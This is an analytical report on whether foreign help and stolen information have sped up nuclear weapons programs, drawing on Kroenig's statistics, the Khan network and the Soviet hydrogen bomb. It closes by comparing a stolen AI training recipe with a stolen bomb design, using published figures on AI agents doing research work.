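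Kroenig also used matching to try to make the comparison fairer. Recipients had industrial capacity in 75% of their country-years, compared with 23% for other countries, and a long-running rival in 76%, compared with 27%. He paired each recipient country-year with the most similar one from a country without help and discarded the rest. After matching, the comparison group had industrial capacity in 73% of its country-years and a rival in 74%.

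After matching, the hazard ratio among all states rose from 8.1 to about 13, so differences in industry and rivalry don't explain his result. But he did not match countries on whether they had a weapons program, so the matching could pair a recipient that badly wanted a bomb with an equally industrialized country that didn't want one. The higher figure is therefore no better than 4.4 as an estimate of how much help raises a program's chances.

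### From a hazard ratio to a waiting time

Converting a hazard ratio of 4.4 into years requires an assumption about how likely a program without help is to succeed each year. The ratio does not mean that a program with help takes less than a quarter of the time. The following illustration is not a finding of Kroenig's study.

Suppose that a country with a weapons program and no help has a 3% chance of getting the bomb each year. This is roughly realistic, because Kroenig's model of the 18 states covers 398 country-years with at most nine first weapons, or about 2% a year. The chance that the country still has no bomb after *n* years is 0.97^n, which falls to one half after about 23 years. With help, at a hazard ratio of 4.4, the chance is 0.97^(4.4n), which falls to one half after about five years.

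| Hazard ratio | Source | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help | 23 years |
| 1.1 | Low end of the interval | 21 years |
| 4.4 | Best estimate | 5 years |
| 17 | High end of the interval | 1.3 years |

On these assumptions, the best estimate of the time saved is about 18 years, but it could be anything from two years to more than 21.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed 3%. A country with strong physics and a large industry would have a better chance each year. If its chance without help were 20%, the median wait would be about three years. The same hazard ratio of 4.4 would reduce that to about eight months, shortening the wait by less than two and a half years.

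A wait of eight months is too short for a bomb program. The illustration uses the same chance of success for a country's first year as for its tenth, but plants take years to build, so the real chance starts near zero and stays near zero when multiplied by 4.4. None of the twelve recipients had a bomb within five years of first receiving help, although some, such as Japan, were not trying to build one.

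Even a precise hazard ratio would not distinguish help that makes programs faster from help that makes them more likely to succeed. Suppose ten countries with help and ten without it start programs in the same year, and every successful program takes exactly eight years. Eight of the programs with help succeed, but only two of the others do. In the eighth year, the chance of getting a bomb is 80% with help and 20% without it, which gives a hazard ratio of four even though help did not make any successful program finish sooner.

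Kroenig's explanation of why help matters covers both a program's speed and its survival. He argues that proven designs and experienced technicians reduce trial and error, which should save time. He also argues that help lowers costs and can give a country most of what it needs before other governments react. By the time American intelligence agencies understood how far Israel had got, the United States had few ways left to dissuade it. Help of this second kind can keep a program alive without speeding up any of its work.

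### Plants, theft and the choice of recipients

All twelve recipients received help with reprocessing. Israel, Pakistan and Libya also received a weapon design, but no country received only a design, so the data cannot show how much a design helps by itself. If the hazard ratio of 4.4 is right, it describes the effect of help that nearly always included equipment or people.

Kroenig counted only help that a state chose to give, which excludes theft. The Soviet Union and Britain are two of the six countries that got a bomb "without help," although Soviet spies sent home thousands of pages and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If stolen papers and experienced scientists sped up their programs, the comparison group of countries without help did better than it would have with no help of any kind. The study would then understate the value of help in the broader sense.

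The yes-or-no coding also hides large differences. From 1980 onward Egypt has the same value as Israel, which received far more assistance. Kroenig excluded reactors, so the large one that France built for Israel does not count. Pakistan counts as a recipient from 1974, years before it received material or a design from China.

Suppliers also did not choose recipients at random. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that who received help depended most on the supplier's own strategic position. States were more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help one much weaker than themselves. A country with a dangerous enemy has reason to want a bomb and might have built one anyway, which would make the help look more effective than it was. The bias could also go the other way, since countries that could build their own plants had less need to ask for them.

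A supplier may also choose a recipient because it doesn't know how capable that country is. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model in which governments give technical help partly to learn how good a country's scientists are, so they can judge what else to offer in return for restraint. The model assumes that help brings a bomb sooner, so it is not evidence for that effect. But if governments behave this way, the recipients' own abilities affect how much help they get, which makes it hard for a statistical study to separate the effect of the help from the effect of those abilities.

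The small number of successes is a more basic limit. Kroenig's result held when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan from the analysis one at a time, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two of them. He points out that removing two leaves only one country that received help and then got a bomb.

The study therefore depends on the histories of the three countries, which historians and political scientists disagree about. Anyone who thinks China would have tested a bomb in 1964 without Soviet help, or that Pakistan gained little from the Chinese design, has reason to doubt the hazard ratio. The model cannot settle those disputes because it includes only the facts that each country received help and later had a bomb.

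### Does national capability explain the result?

Kroenig controlled for a country's own abilities with two measures, income per person and the yes-or-no measure of industrial capacity. Neither reflects a country's size, and the industrial measure is the same for a country just above the threshold as for the United States.

Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010), in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, added a broader measure, the composite index of national capability. It combines a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. With the index in the model, they found that help had little effect on the probability of getting a bomb.

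Their objection is most convincing for China, which had an enormous population and army regardless of Soviet help. It is less convincing for Israel, which in 1967 had fewer than three million people and a tiny share of the world's steel and energy, so a high score on the index can't explain its bomb.

Adding one more control can easily remove an effect that rests on three successes, whether or not the effect is real. If the index accounts for China's bomb, only Israel and Pakistan are left as evidence that help works, and Kroenig's result is fragile with so few countries behind it. Bowen and colleagues therefore give a good reason to distrust the size of his estimate, but their title goes too far, because failing to find an effect in so few cases doesn't show that help has no effect.

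The dispute is partly about how to measure what a country could have done by itself. In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used a scale that counted how many of several assets a country had, such as uranium deposits, metallurgists, nuclear engineers and a chemical industry that could make nitric acid. Each asset counted equally, so having uranium deposits raised a country's score as much as having nuclear engineers.

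*Introducing ν-CLEAR* (Smith and Spaniel 2020) estimates nuclear proficiency with a method that examiners use to score tests, in which some questions reveal more about a student's ability than others. Its estimates also allow for measurement error, which matters for studies of assistance because recipients were already more industrialized than other countries. If a model uses a poor measure of their ability, it adjusts for only part of that advantage, and its estimate of the effect of foreign help may include the rest.

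### Starting a program and finishing one

Foreign assistance could lead a country to start a weapons program or help an existing one. Only the second effect is about how much time the assistance saves, but many studies combine the two or look mainly at the first.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. These agreements covered much that Kroenig left out, including training for scientists and supplying research and power reactors. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons program and to get the bomb, especially if they faced a security threat.

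Kroenig got a different result for reactors. When he added a measure of whether a country had ever received foreign help to build one, recipients were less likely to get a bomb in all of his models, though the difference was statistically significant in only some. Kroenig's measure covered help with building reactors, while Fuhrmann's data covered signed agreements. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. For those countries, an agreement may be a better sign of a government's interest in nuclear technology than of any new ability.

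Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology. Miller counts their work among the studies that link help to a greater likelihood of pursuing or acquiring weapons. They found the link for aid with the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used reactor fuel. Fuel-cycle skills are the civilian skills closest to those needed to produce fissile material. But a government that already plans to build a bomb also has a reason to ask for this kind of aid, so the link does not show that the aid came before the plan.

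Miller studied starting a nuclear weapons program separately from finishing one. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy program if it had a power reactor running or under construction.

| | With an energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons program each year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programs since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

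The first row is weak evidence that energy programs lead countries to start weapons programs, because 0.51% of the 780 country-years in that group is only about four starts. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting were only 40% higher with an energy program, a difference that could easily be chance. Industrial capacity made the odds about seven times as high. Countries with a reactor already running started weapons programs at a lower rate than other countries, 0.17% compared with 0.25%.

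The second row is more relevant to the time saved, and it shows almost no difference. That result depends on how one classifies North Korea. Miller counts it as having no energy program, although an international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped the following year. Moving North Korea to the other group changes the success rates to 50% and 29%. With two other published lists of weapons programs, the advantage of an energy program shrinks to a few percentage points or reverses. The table records only whether each program succeeded, so it would look the same whether energy programs had saved the successful countries five years or none.

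Miller thinks energy programs make a bomb technically easier to build, but political obstacles offset this advantage. Reactors attract scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. They also make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, since only twelve countries produce fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor.

Suppliers created some of those obstacles deliberately. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, explains that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements. The most important of these is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have promised not to build nuclear weapons. She argues that offers of help persuaded countries to join, and that joining made it harder for them to seek a bomb later.

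Some statistical evidence supports the second half of her argument. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compared treaty members with similar non-members. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a member had a 1.14% chance. But countries that never wanted a bomb had little reason not to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to allow for this by estimating how likely each country was to join, but CSIS points out that governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide their intentions.

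Civilian help may therefore discourage some countries from starting a program while making the work easier for those that start one anyway. These two effects could cancel out in a study that counts bombs among all countries, so finding no effect there would not mean that help saves no time. This is another reason to give more weight to Kroenig's comparison of the 18 states with programs, even though its interval is so wide.

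### More explanations than bombs

By the mid-2010s, researchers had published more than thirty factors said to predict which countries seek or get nuclear weapons. Only about a third as many countries have ever built such weapons, so some factors will fit the record by luck. The political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 of the factors in 2016.

*More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) describes how Bell tested factors that might explain the spread of nuclear weapons. He reran the models with many combinations of controls to see which results survived. He also estimated models on some of the cases and checked how well they predicted the others. Finally, he used random forests, a method that repeatedly splits the data into groups and can detect patterns that ordinary models miss. He found that none of the factors consistently explained or predicted which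 countries sought or acquired nuclear weapons.

Bell's results suggest that readers should not put much trust in the exact size of any effect in this field, including a hazard ratio of 4.4. He did not conclude that these factors have no effect. A real cause can look weak in a statistical model if it works indirectly or if researchers measure it badly.

Solingen and Malnight largely agree with Bell, and they also criticize most of the models for estimating one average effect for each factor without letting it depend on the others. Kroenig's model applies the same hazard ratio to every recipient of foreign help, whether it had a large chemical industry or almost none, and whether it was short of material or of a design. But the time a design saves depends on how soon the material will be ready. Estimating such differences would require several countries of each kind, and only three recipients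 in the data built a bomb.

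## When has transferred information failed to help, or slowed a program down?

Stolen information saves no time if the recipient can't use it. It can even slow a program down if it leads engineers to give up an easier design they could have built themselves. The most likely example is Pakistan's centrifuge program, which dropped a simple machine for a more complicated one that A. Q. Khan had copied in Europe. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and it helped some of them much more than others. The Soviet hydrogen bomb program may be another case, because the first ideas that spies sent home concerned an approach that didn't work. In both cases, the evidence that the information was bad is stronger than the evidence that it caused a delay.

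### The plans Khan brought home

In May 1972, Khan joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam that was a major subcontractor for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company developing centrifuges to enrich uranium for power plants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, he got access to top-secret files on every part of the process over the next three and a half years. In December 1975 he went home to Pakistan with designs he had copied.

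The centrifuge designs that Khan stole from Urenco were not very good. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery points out in his 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Urenco had abandoned this centrifuge before the theft, and that the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. The plans also left out why Urenco's engineers had chosen one material or measurement over another. Without those reasons, engineers in a country that can't buy the same material can't tell which substitutes are safe.

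The machine was also hard to build. A centrifuge enriches more uranium if its spinning tube is longer and faster, but on the way to full speed a long tube passes through speeds at which vibration can destroy it. Khan's design joined several tubes together, so it had to pass through those speeds. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge with a single tube that never reached those speeds. Montgomery writes that switching to Khan's design forced Pakistan to change all its enrichment plans, which caused delays.

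### Six years against two

R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Montgomery cites his estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while domestic programs with simpler centrifuges took two years on average.

If Pakistan would have matched the average, the stolen plans cost it four years:

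time saved = unaided time − actual time = 2 − 6 = −4 years

Pakistan had less industry than many of the countries Kemp studied, so it might well have been slower than average. But it would have had to take three times as long as average for the theft not to have lost it time. At face value, the comparison is fairly strong evidence that Pakistan chose the wrong machine.

Montgomery doesn't say what Kemp counted as the start of a program or as a completed design, and in Pakistan's case different milestones give very different durations. The first two dates below come from a Carnegie Endowment chronology, and the third comes from Arab News' *The road to Pakistan’s uranium enrichment*, an account by someone who worked on the program.

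| Milestone | Date | Time since Khan's laboratory opened |
|---|---|---|
| Khan founds his enrichment laboratory | July 1976 | – |
| Working prototypes, first enriched uranium | April 1978 | 20 months |
| Production of weapons-grade uranium | By 1983 | About 7 years |

If Kemp's two-year average for the simple programs measures the time to a first working machine, Pakistan was no slower than they were, and the stolen plans did not delay it. If the average measures the time to a design ready for mass production, it should be compared with Pakistan's six years. Comparing two years with six is unfair only if Kemp used an early milestone for the simple programs and a late one for Pakistan.

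The two figures also describe different machines. A simple centrifuge may be ready sooner, but it enriches less, so a country needs more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simple machine takes two years to develop, and that building enough of them and enriching uranium for one bomb takes another five. The advanced machine takes six years to develop, but building enough of them and enriching the same amount of uranium takes only two more. The simple route then takes seven years and the advanced one eight, so choosing the advanced machine delays the uranium by one year, although the machine takes four years longer to develop.

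The home-grown programs had information to work with too. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador, summarizes Kemp as finding that thirteen of the twenty countries had no outside help, and that what they needed to know had long been public. Since publications are also transferred information, Kemp's comparison suggests that public information about a simple machine helped them more than secret information about a complicated one. It doesn't show that countries do better without information from more advanced programs.

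Some people who know Pakistan's program well would dispute even that. David Albright and Hinderstein (2006) write in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. A participant writing in Arab News says the program achieved "success in record time," but someone who worked on it 16 to 18 hours a day is unlikely to say otherwise. By contrast, Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which many developing countries could now match. This suggests the simple route was feasible for Pakistan, but nobody knows whether its engineers would have made it work in two years or six.

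Even if the centrifuge was delayed, that may not have delayed the bomb. Pakistan already had the Chinese uranium, and by 1983 it was making its own, seven years before Kroenig's date for its first weapon. If those dates are right, having the centrifuge four years earlier would probably have given Pakistan a larger stockpile but not an earlier first weapon.

### What Khan's customers got

Khan built a network of foreign businessmen and engineers to buy parts for Pakistan, and from the late 1980s he also used it to sell. He sold Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, and the better model that replaced it, the P-2. The sales in the table come mostly from Albright and Hinderstein.

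| Country | What Khan sold or offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 designs and samples from 1987, surplus P-1 machines in 1994–95, P-2 drawings by 1996 | Built thousands of centrifuges |
| Iraq | A bomb design and help with enrichment, offered in 1990 | Suspected a trap and received nothing |
| Libya | P-1 machines from 1997, then an order for a complete P-2 plant, and a bomb design | Gave up in 2003 with the plant unfinished |
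| North Korea | Centrifuge parts and know-how in the 1990s | Made P-2-type centrifuges at home, probably by 2009 |

Iraq was suspicious of an offer of help, as Beria was of the first British reports. In October 1990 a man who said he represented Khan offered Iraqi intelligence designs for a nuclear weapon. The scientists in the weapons program feared a sting and asked for a sample first. The Gulf War began three months later, and former leaders of the program told inspectors that no sample ever came. The offer may have been genuine, but the scientists had no quick way to check.

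Libya benefited least from what it ordered, although it ordered the most. It wanted 10,000 P-2 centrifuges and a workshop to make more. When the program ended, it had received many parts but not enough to assemble one complete centrifuge from that order. Libya also had a set of bomb drawings, which it later handed to inspectors. The drawings covered at least 95% of the weapon, and Albright and Hinderstein judged them precise enough for Libya to make most of the parts with confidence that they would work. Libya said it had never used the drawings or tried to assess their quality. They saved no time, but that is hardly evidence about their value, since nobody worked from them.

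Montgomery's *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) concluded from the technical progress of Iran, Libya and North Korea that all three had been "unable to significantly cut development times." He was writing a year before North Korea's first nuclear test, when it was easier to believe that none of the three would get very far. In his 2025 essay, he addresses the test by noting that North Korea used plutonium. Khan's network had sold it help with uranium, so the network can't have brought the first test forward by much.

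### Montgomery's explanation

The essay divides the spread of a technology into stages. Countries first get access to it, then have to put it to work and fit it into the rest of their program, while other governments try to stop them. Getting the plans completes only the first stage, and Montgomery describes four main obstacles that come after it.

First, transferred information can fail to help because the recipient lacks tacit knowledge. Pakistan had plans but not the people who wrote them. Its customers were a step further removed, since their plans and second-hand machines came from engineers who had themselves learned from incomplete papers. Montgomery concluded from this in 2005 that if the skill was concentrated in Pakistan and each customer depended on Pakistan for it, closing down that one supplier would do more than pursuing the buyers one by one.

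The customers did get some contact with experienced people. Iran held 13 meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, some about technical problems, and Libyans received training. Khan's network therefore sold some of the knowledge that documents leave out, though probably much less than the Chinese technicians had brought to Pakistan.

Transferred information also helps less when the recipient lacks *absorptive capacity*, the skills, industry and organization needed to use it. (Montgomery calls it absorption capacity.) This includes money, engineers, and the ability to run experiments and stay focused on a problem. Plans contain hidden assumptions about this capacity. Urenco's engineers could count on precision workshops and specialized suppliers nearby, so they didn't need to explain in their plans how to manage without them. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have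 the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how."

Kemp agrees about Libya, although he gives technology much less weight than Montgomery does. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research and development program, and that politics, bureaucracy and culture seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He based this on 21 centrifuge programs and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. His conclusion resembles Hymans's argument about badly managed programs, and it implies that Libya's program would have failed even with better documents.

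The third obstacle is dependence on suppliers, because a recipient that can't make the parts has to keep buying them. Each P-2 centrifuge has about 100 different components, so Libya's order came to roughly a million parts, which the network planned to have workshops in several countries make. If, for illustration, each kind of component had an independent 99% chance of arriving usable, the chance of receiving all 100 kinds in usable condition would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. One of the two sample P-2 machines that Libya received in 2000 lacked a protective coating and was useless for enriching uranium.

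The last obstacle is exposure to detection and sabotage, since buying parts leaves traces. Because Khan's customers all wanted similar components, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya. In October 2003, after tracking centrifuge parts from the factory, they had the German-owned ship carrying them diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its program that December, and Pakistan arrested Khan two months later. What governments learned about the centrifuges also helped those who sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, most famously with the computer worm Stuxnet.

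Montgomery counts the whole episode as a success for nonproliferation because the technology was difficult to use and exposed its users. That seems too generous. Khan was in business for about 16 years. Albright and Hinderstein describe years in which the United States knew a good deal about him and failed to stop him, partly because it wanted other things from Pakistan. They also thought that if the network had not been exposed, Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the 2000s.

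Exposure also differs from the other three obstacles because it came from ordering equipment. A country that only copied documents and made everything itself would have given foreign agencies much less to follow.

### Stolen ideas for the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion, in which light atoms such as hydrogen join and release energy. The first American idea for one, later called the classical Super, was to ignite one end of a mass of liquid heavy hydrogen and let the reaction spread through the rest. By 1950 American calculations suggested that the reaction would die out. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach.

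The Soviet Union had heard about the classical Super long before that. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, intelligence on the American work began to arrive in 1945. Soviet scientists learned of possible plans for the bomb, and of the special properties of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, more than three years before anyone published them. They did not learn how to build the bomb, since the Americans didn't know either.

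There is no good way to tell whether the stolen idea for a hydrogen bomb, which was a bad one, slowed the Soviet program overall. A group under Zeldovich spent years on a version of it, and those physicists could have been doing something else. But the intelligence reports also gave the Soviet government a reason to take the hydrogen bomb seriously. They were part of the reason it set up a second group in 1948, after Fuchs had sent more material, to check Zeldovich's calculations. The physicist Igor Tamm led this group, and one of his younger colleagues, Andrei Sakharov, soon thought of a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

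The theft may have neither helped nor slowed the Soviet program much, because Soviet physicists could have made the same mistake unaided. In the autumn of 1945 one of them, Yakov Frenkel, suggested to Kurchatov that the heat of an atomic bomb could make hydrogen fuse into helium. He didn't know that Kurchatov already had intelligence on the subject. That October the London Times reported a speech in which the physicist Mark Oliphant said it was possible to make a bomb 100 times as powerful as those dropped on Japan.

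The dates show no sign of a large delay. The United States took more than seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first full hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952. From its own first atomic test, the Soviet Union took four years to reach Sakharov's bomb, which got only part of its energy from fusion, and a little over six to reach a more powerful two-stage bomb, in 1955. The Americans had also lost time on the classical Super, so a rival that copied their mistake was not necessarily worse off than they were.

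### Was the information to blame?

A slow program with foreign help may have been slow for other reasons. Montgomery makes this point, citing his 2013 chapter "Stop Helping Me." He writes that those who seek help are often the least able to use it, so the net result may be little or no change. The chapter's subtitle makes a stronger claim, that assistance can impede nuclear programs. Libya's failure fits the weaker claim. Its industry was weak, its program was badly run, and it may not have been committed to building a bomb, perhaps wanting the program partly as a bargaining chip. Libya probably would not have enriched uranium any sooner without Khan's help.

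Transferred information can have made things worse only if a country gave up a workable alternative to use it. Among the four countries that bought or used the information, there is evidence of this only for Pakistan. Kemp thinks almost anyone could build a simple centrifuge, so Iran and Libya might have succeeded if they had tried, but neither is known to have dropped one for Khan's.

Governments once expected outside help to speed up nuclear weapons programs. In a report released by the National Security Archive, Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for a weapons program, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it faster.

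Iran's record partly supports this. When inspectors first saw its centrifuges in February 2003, they recognized a Dutch design with distinctive modifications. Albright and Hinderstein concluded that even a few drawings and components had let Iran "skip many difficult research steps." Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges when Jenkins wrote about Kemp's study, so it seems unlikely that the transferred information failed.

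Iran's progress was slow even with purchased designs. It got the first ones in 1987 and seems to have been ready to assemble a pilot plant only in the mid-1990s. That is longer than the six years Kemp gives Pakistan, although Iran may not have been in the same hurry. Iranian engineers also realized that the P-1 was a poor design, but they did not test a centrifuge based on a new one until 2009. The purchase probably got Iran started earlier but then kept it working with a poor machine. Whether it helped overall depends on how soon Iran would otherwise have built a simple centrifuge, which we can't tell from Iran's own history.

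North Korea did better with much the same goods. It chose the P-2 over the P-1 and moved quickly to make the parts itself. Its earlier foreign order for aluminum tubes gave its plans away, but nobody managed to stop the program. Its uranium plant came too late for the first test but has since added to its stockpile.

Comparing the two countries suggests that a capable recipient can limit the damage from bad information by testing what it receives and discarding what fails. Soviet scientists checked Fuchs's description of the atomic bomb before they relied on it, and the group that checked the classical Super came up with a better design. Checking takes time, but usually less than building the wrong thing. It also takes skilled people, and the programs that have them need stolen plans least.

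A bad design is also harder to replace than to recognize. Once a program has ordered parts, trained staff and laid out a plant for one machine, switching to another means redoing much of that work. This happened to Pakistan when it switched to Khan's plans, and to Iran when it tried to move on from them. Pakistan could have reduced the risk by keeping a small team on the simple centrifuge until the stolen one was shown to work. The Americans had kept alternatives going in this way at Oak Ridge, but they had far more engineers to spare.

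## How does a stolen AI training recipe differ from a stolen bomb design?

A stolen training recipe is probably easier to use than a stolen bomb design. Much of it is code that a rival can run and test within days, and AI agents can now do some of the engineering that the rival's own staff have not yet learned. But the rival still needs a huge number of chips, and the lab it stole from keeps improving its models. Falling behind in this way mattered less for the Soviet Union, because the four-year-old design it copied in 1949 still gave it an atomic bomb.

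### What a recipe contains

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes text and other data. The *training recipe* is what the lab's staff decided and wrote to produce the weights, and it does not include the weights themselves. It covers the structure of the network, the choice and cleaning of the data, the settings that control how fast the weights change, and the code that divides the work among thousands of chips. It also covers the later stages, in which the model practices tasks and an automatic scoring system rewards good answers. Records of failed experiments can also be valuable, because a rival who has them can avoid repeating those experiments.

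AI companies seem to think even general information about their research would help competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That evidence was about the pace of research, so the recipes would presumably help competitors more.

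### Matching the parts

| Bomb program | AI program | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Compute | A bomb uses up its material, but chips can train one model after another |
| Weapon design | Training recipe | A computer can run much of a recipe directly |
| Designers' and engineers' tacit knowledge | Researchers' and engineers' judgment | AI agents can do part of the work |
| Finished bomb | Trained model | Anyone who has the weights can copy the model at almost no cost |

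Compute, like fissile material, is expensive and cannot be sent as a file, but the similarity is limited. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda warns that "fissile material is not compute." Only two isotopes are suitable for a bomb, so inspectors can say roughly how much of each is dangerous. Nobody can name a similar amount of compute, because data and training methods also determine what a model can do.

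Bomb programs and AI labs also do their work in a different order. A bomb program designs the weapon while its plants produce the material, so a stolen design may save no time. An AI lab has to choose a recipe before it can start its main training run, and it needs chips for the experiments that guide that choice. If a rival already has enough chips, stealing a recipe lets it finish its model sooner. If it is still waiting for chips, the recipe may save it no time, because it is in much the same position as Kurchatov was when he was waiting for uranium.

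Judgment is the hardest part to steal. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote in 2016 that doctoral students acquire a "taste" for good research problems, partly by watching how their advisers react to ideas. A stolen recipe records the choices a lab made using such judgment, but it doesn't show how to make the next one. The thief needs little of this judgment to reproduce the lab's current model, but a great deal to build a better one.

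### Running and testing stolen code

Soviet engineers learned from Fuchs's description what to make, but they still had to make it with their own metals and explosives. Running training code, by contrast, carries out the procedure. Computers also need exact instructions, so engineers have to write down many steps that a machinist might do by feel. A training recipe therefore omits less than a set of weapon drawings, although it may not explain why the lab chose a setting or when someone should step in during a training run.

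A rival can also check a stolen recipe, often within hours or days, by training a small model with the stolen settings and comparing the results with the lab's own records. The results should differ if the files are incomplete or planted. Neither Khariton's team nor the Iraqi scientists who received Khan's offer had such a quick test.

Fast feedback shortens relearning in the same way. In the earlier invented example, a team solved 60 problems at three weeks each, which took about three and a half years. At two days each, it would have finished in four months. Real AI projects will not always move that quickly, because some faults appear only in full-size training runs, which can take months and occupy most of a lab's chips.

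Much of the know-how for training AI models is already public. AI engineers have more to draw on than Soviet engineers had in the Smyth Report, including free training software, thousands of papers, and models with released weights. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that, by the end of that period, methods in use across the field had cut the compute needed for a given test score to less than a seventh of its initial level.

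Public know-how shortens the delay that remains after a theft, because a rival that already knows most of the recipe has less to learn after stealing the rest. But it also shortens the time the rival would have needed without the theft. A short delay after a theft would therefore not prove that the theft had saved much time.

### AI agents in place of experienced staff

A nuclear program that lacked skills could get them only from people, but an AI lab can also use agents, which are AI systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

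AI agents have become good at the kind of work a thief would need done. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on tasks relevant to AI research. On tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed half the time at work that takes skilled people up to 27 hours. In coding and in making programs run faster, they usually match or beat the people METR tested.

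METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further), using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The trial compared two AI models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. But a rival adapting stolen training code to its own machines would face many tasks of this kind.

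OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. An experienced person still has to find and fix the failures.

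Tests may also overstate what agents can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's task lengths with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents managed and 41 times as long as Google's managed. This gap is a strong reason not to assume that agents can run a whole project, though OpenAI's own figures still roughly doubled in seven months.

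AI agents remain weakest at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

This weakness would hurt a thief less than a leading lab. The lab's researchers have already made the difficult choices. The thief wants to know whether the code runs and whether a small model reaches the score in the stolen records, and can check both. Agents are therefore likely to help more with copying a recipe than with inventing one.

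Coding agents also use compute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. A rival short of chips can't freely replace missing engineers with agents, because the agents need the same chips as its training runs.

### A lead that keeps moving

The features so far mostly shorten the delay after a theft. But a stolen recipe loses value as the leading lab develops better ones, so a rival could reproduce the model the lab had on the day of the theft and still be well behind.

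The leaders also seem to be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guessed AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the best agents help the leader as well as the thief, and the leader has its newest models before anyone else.

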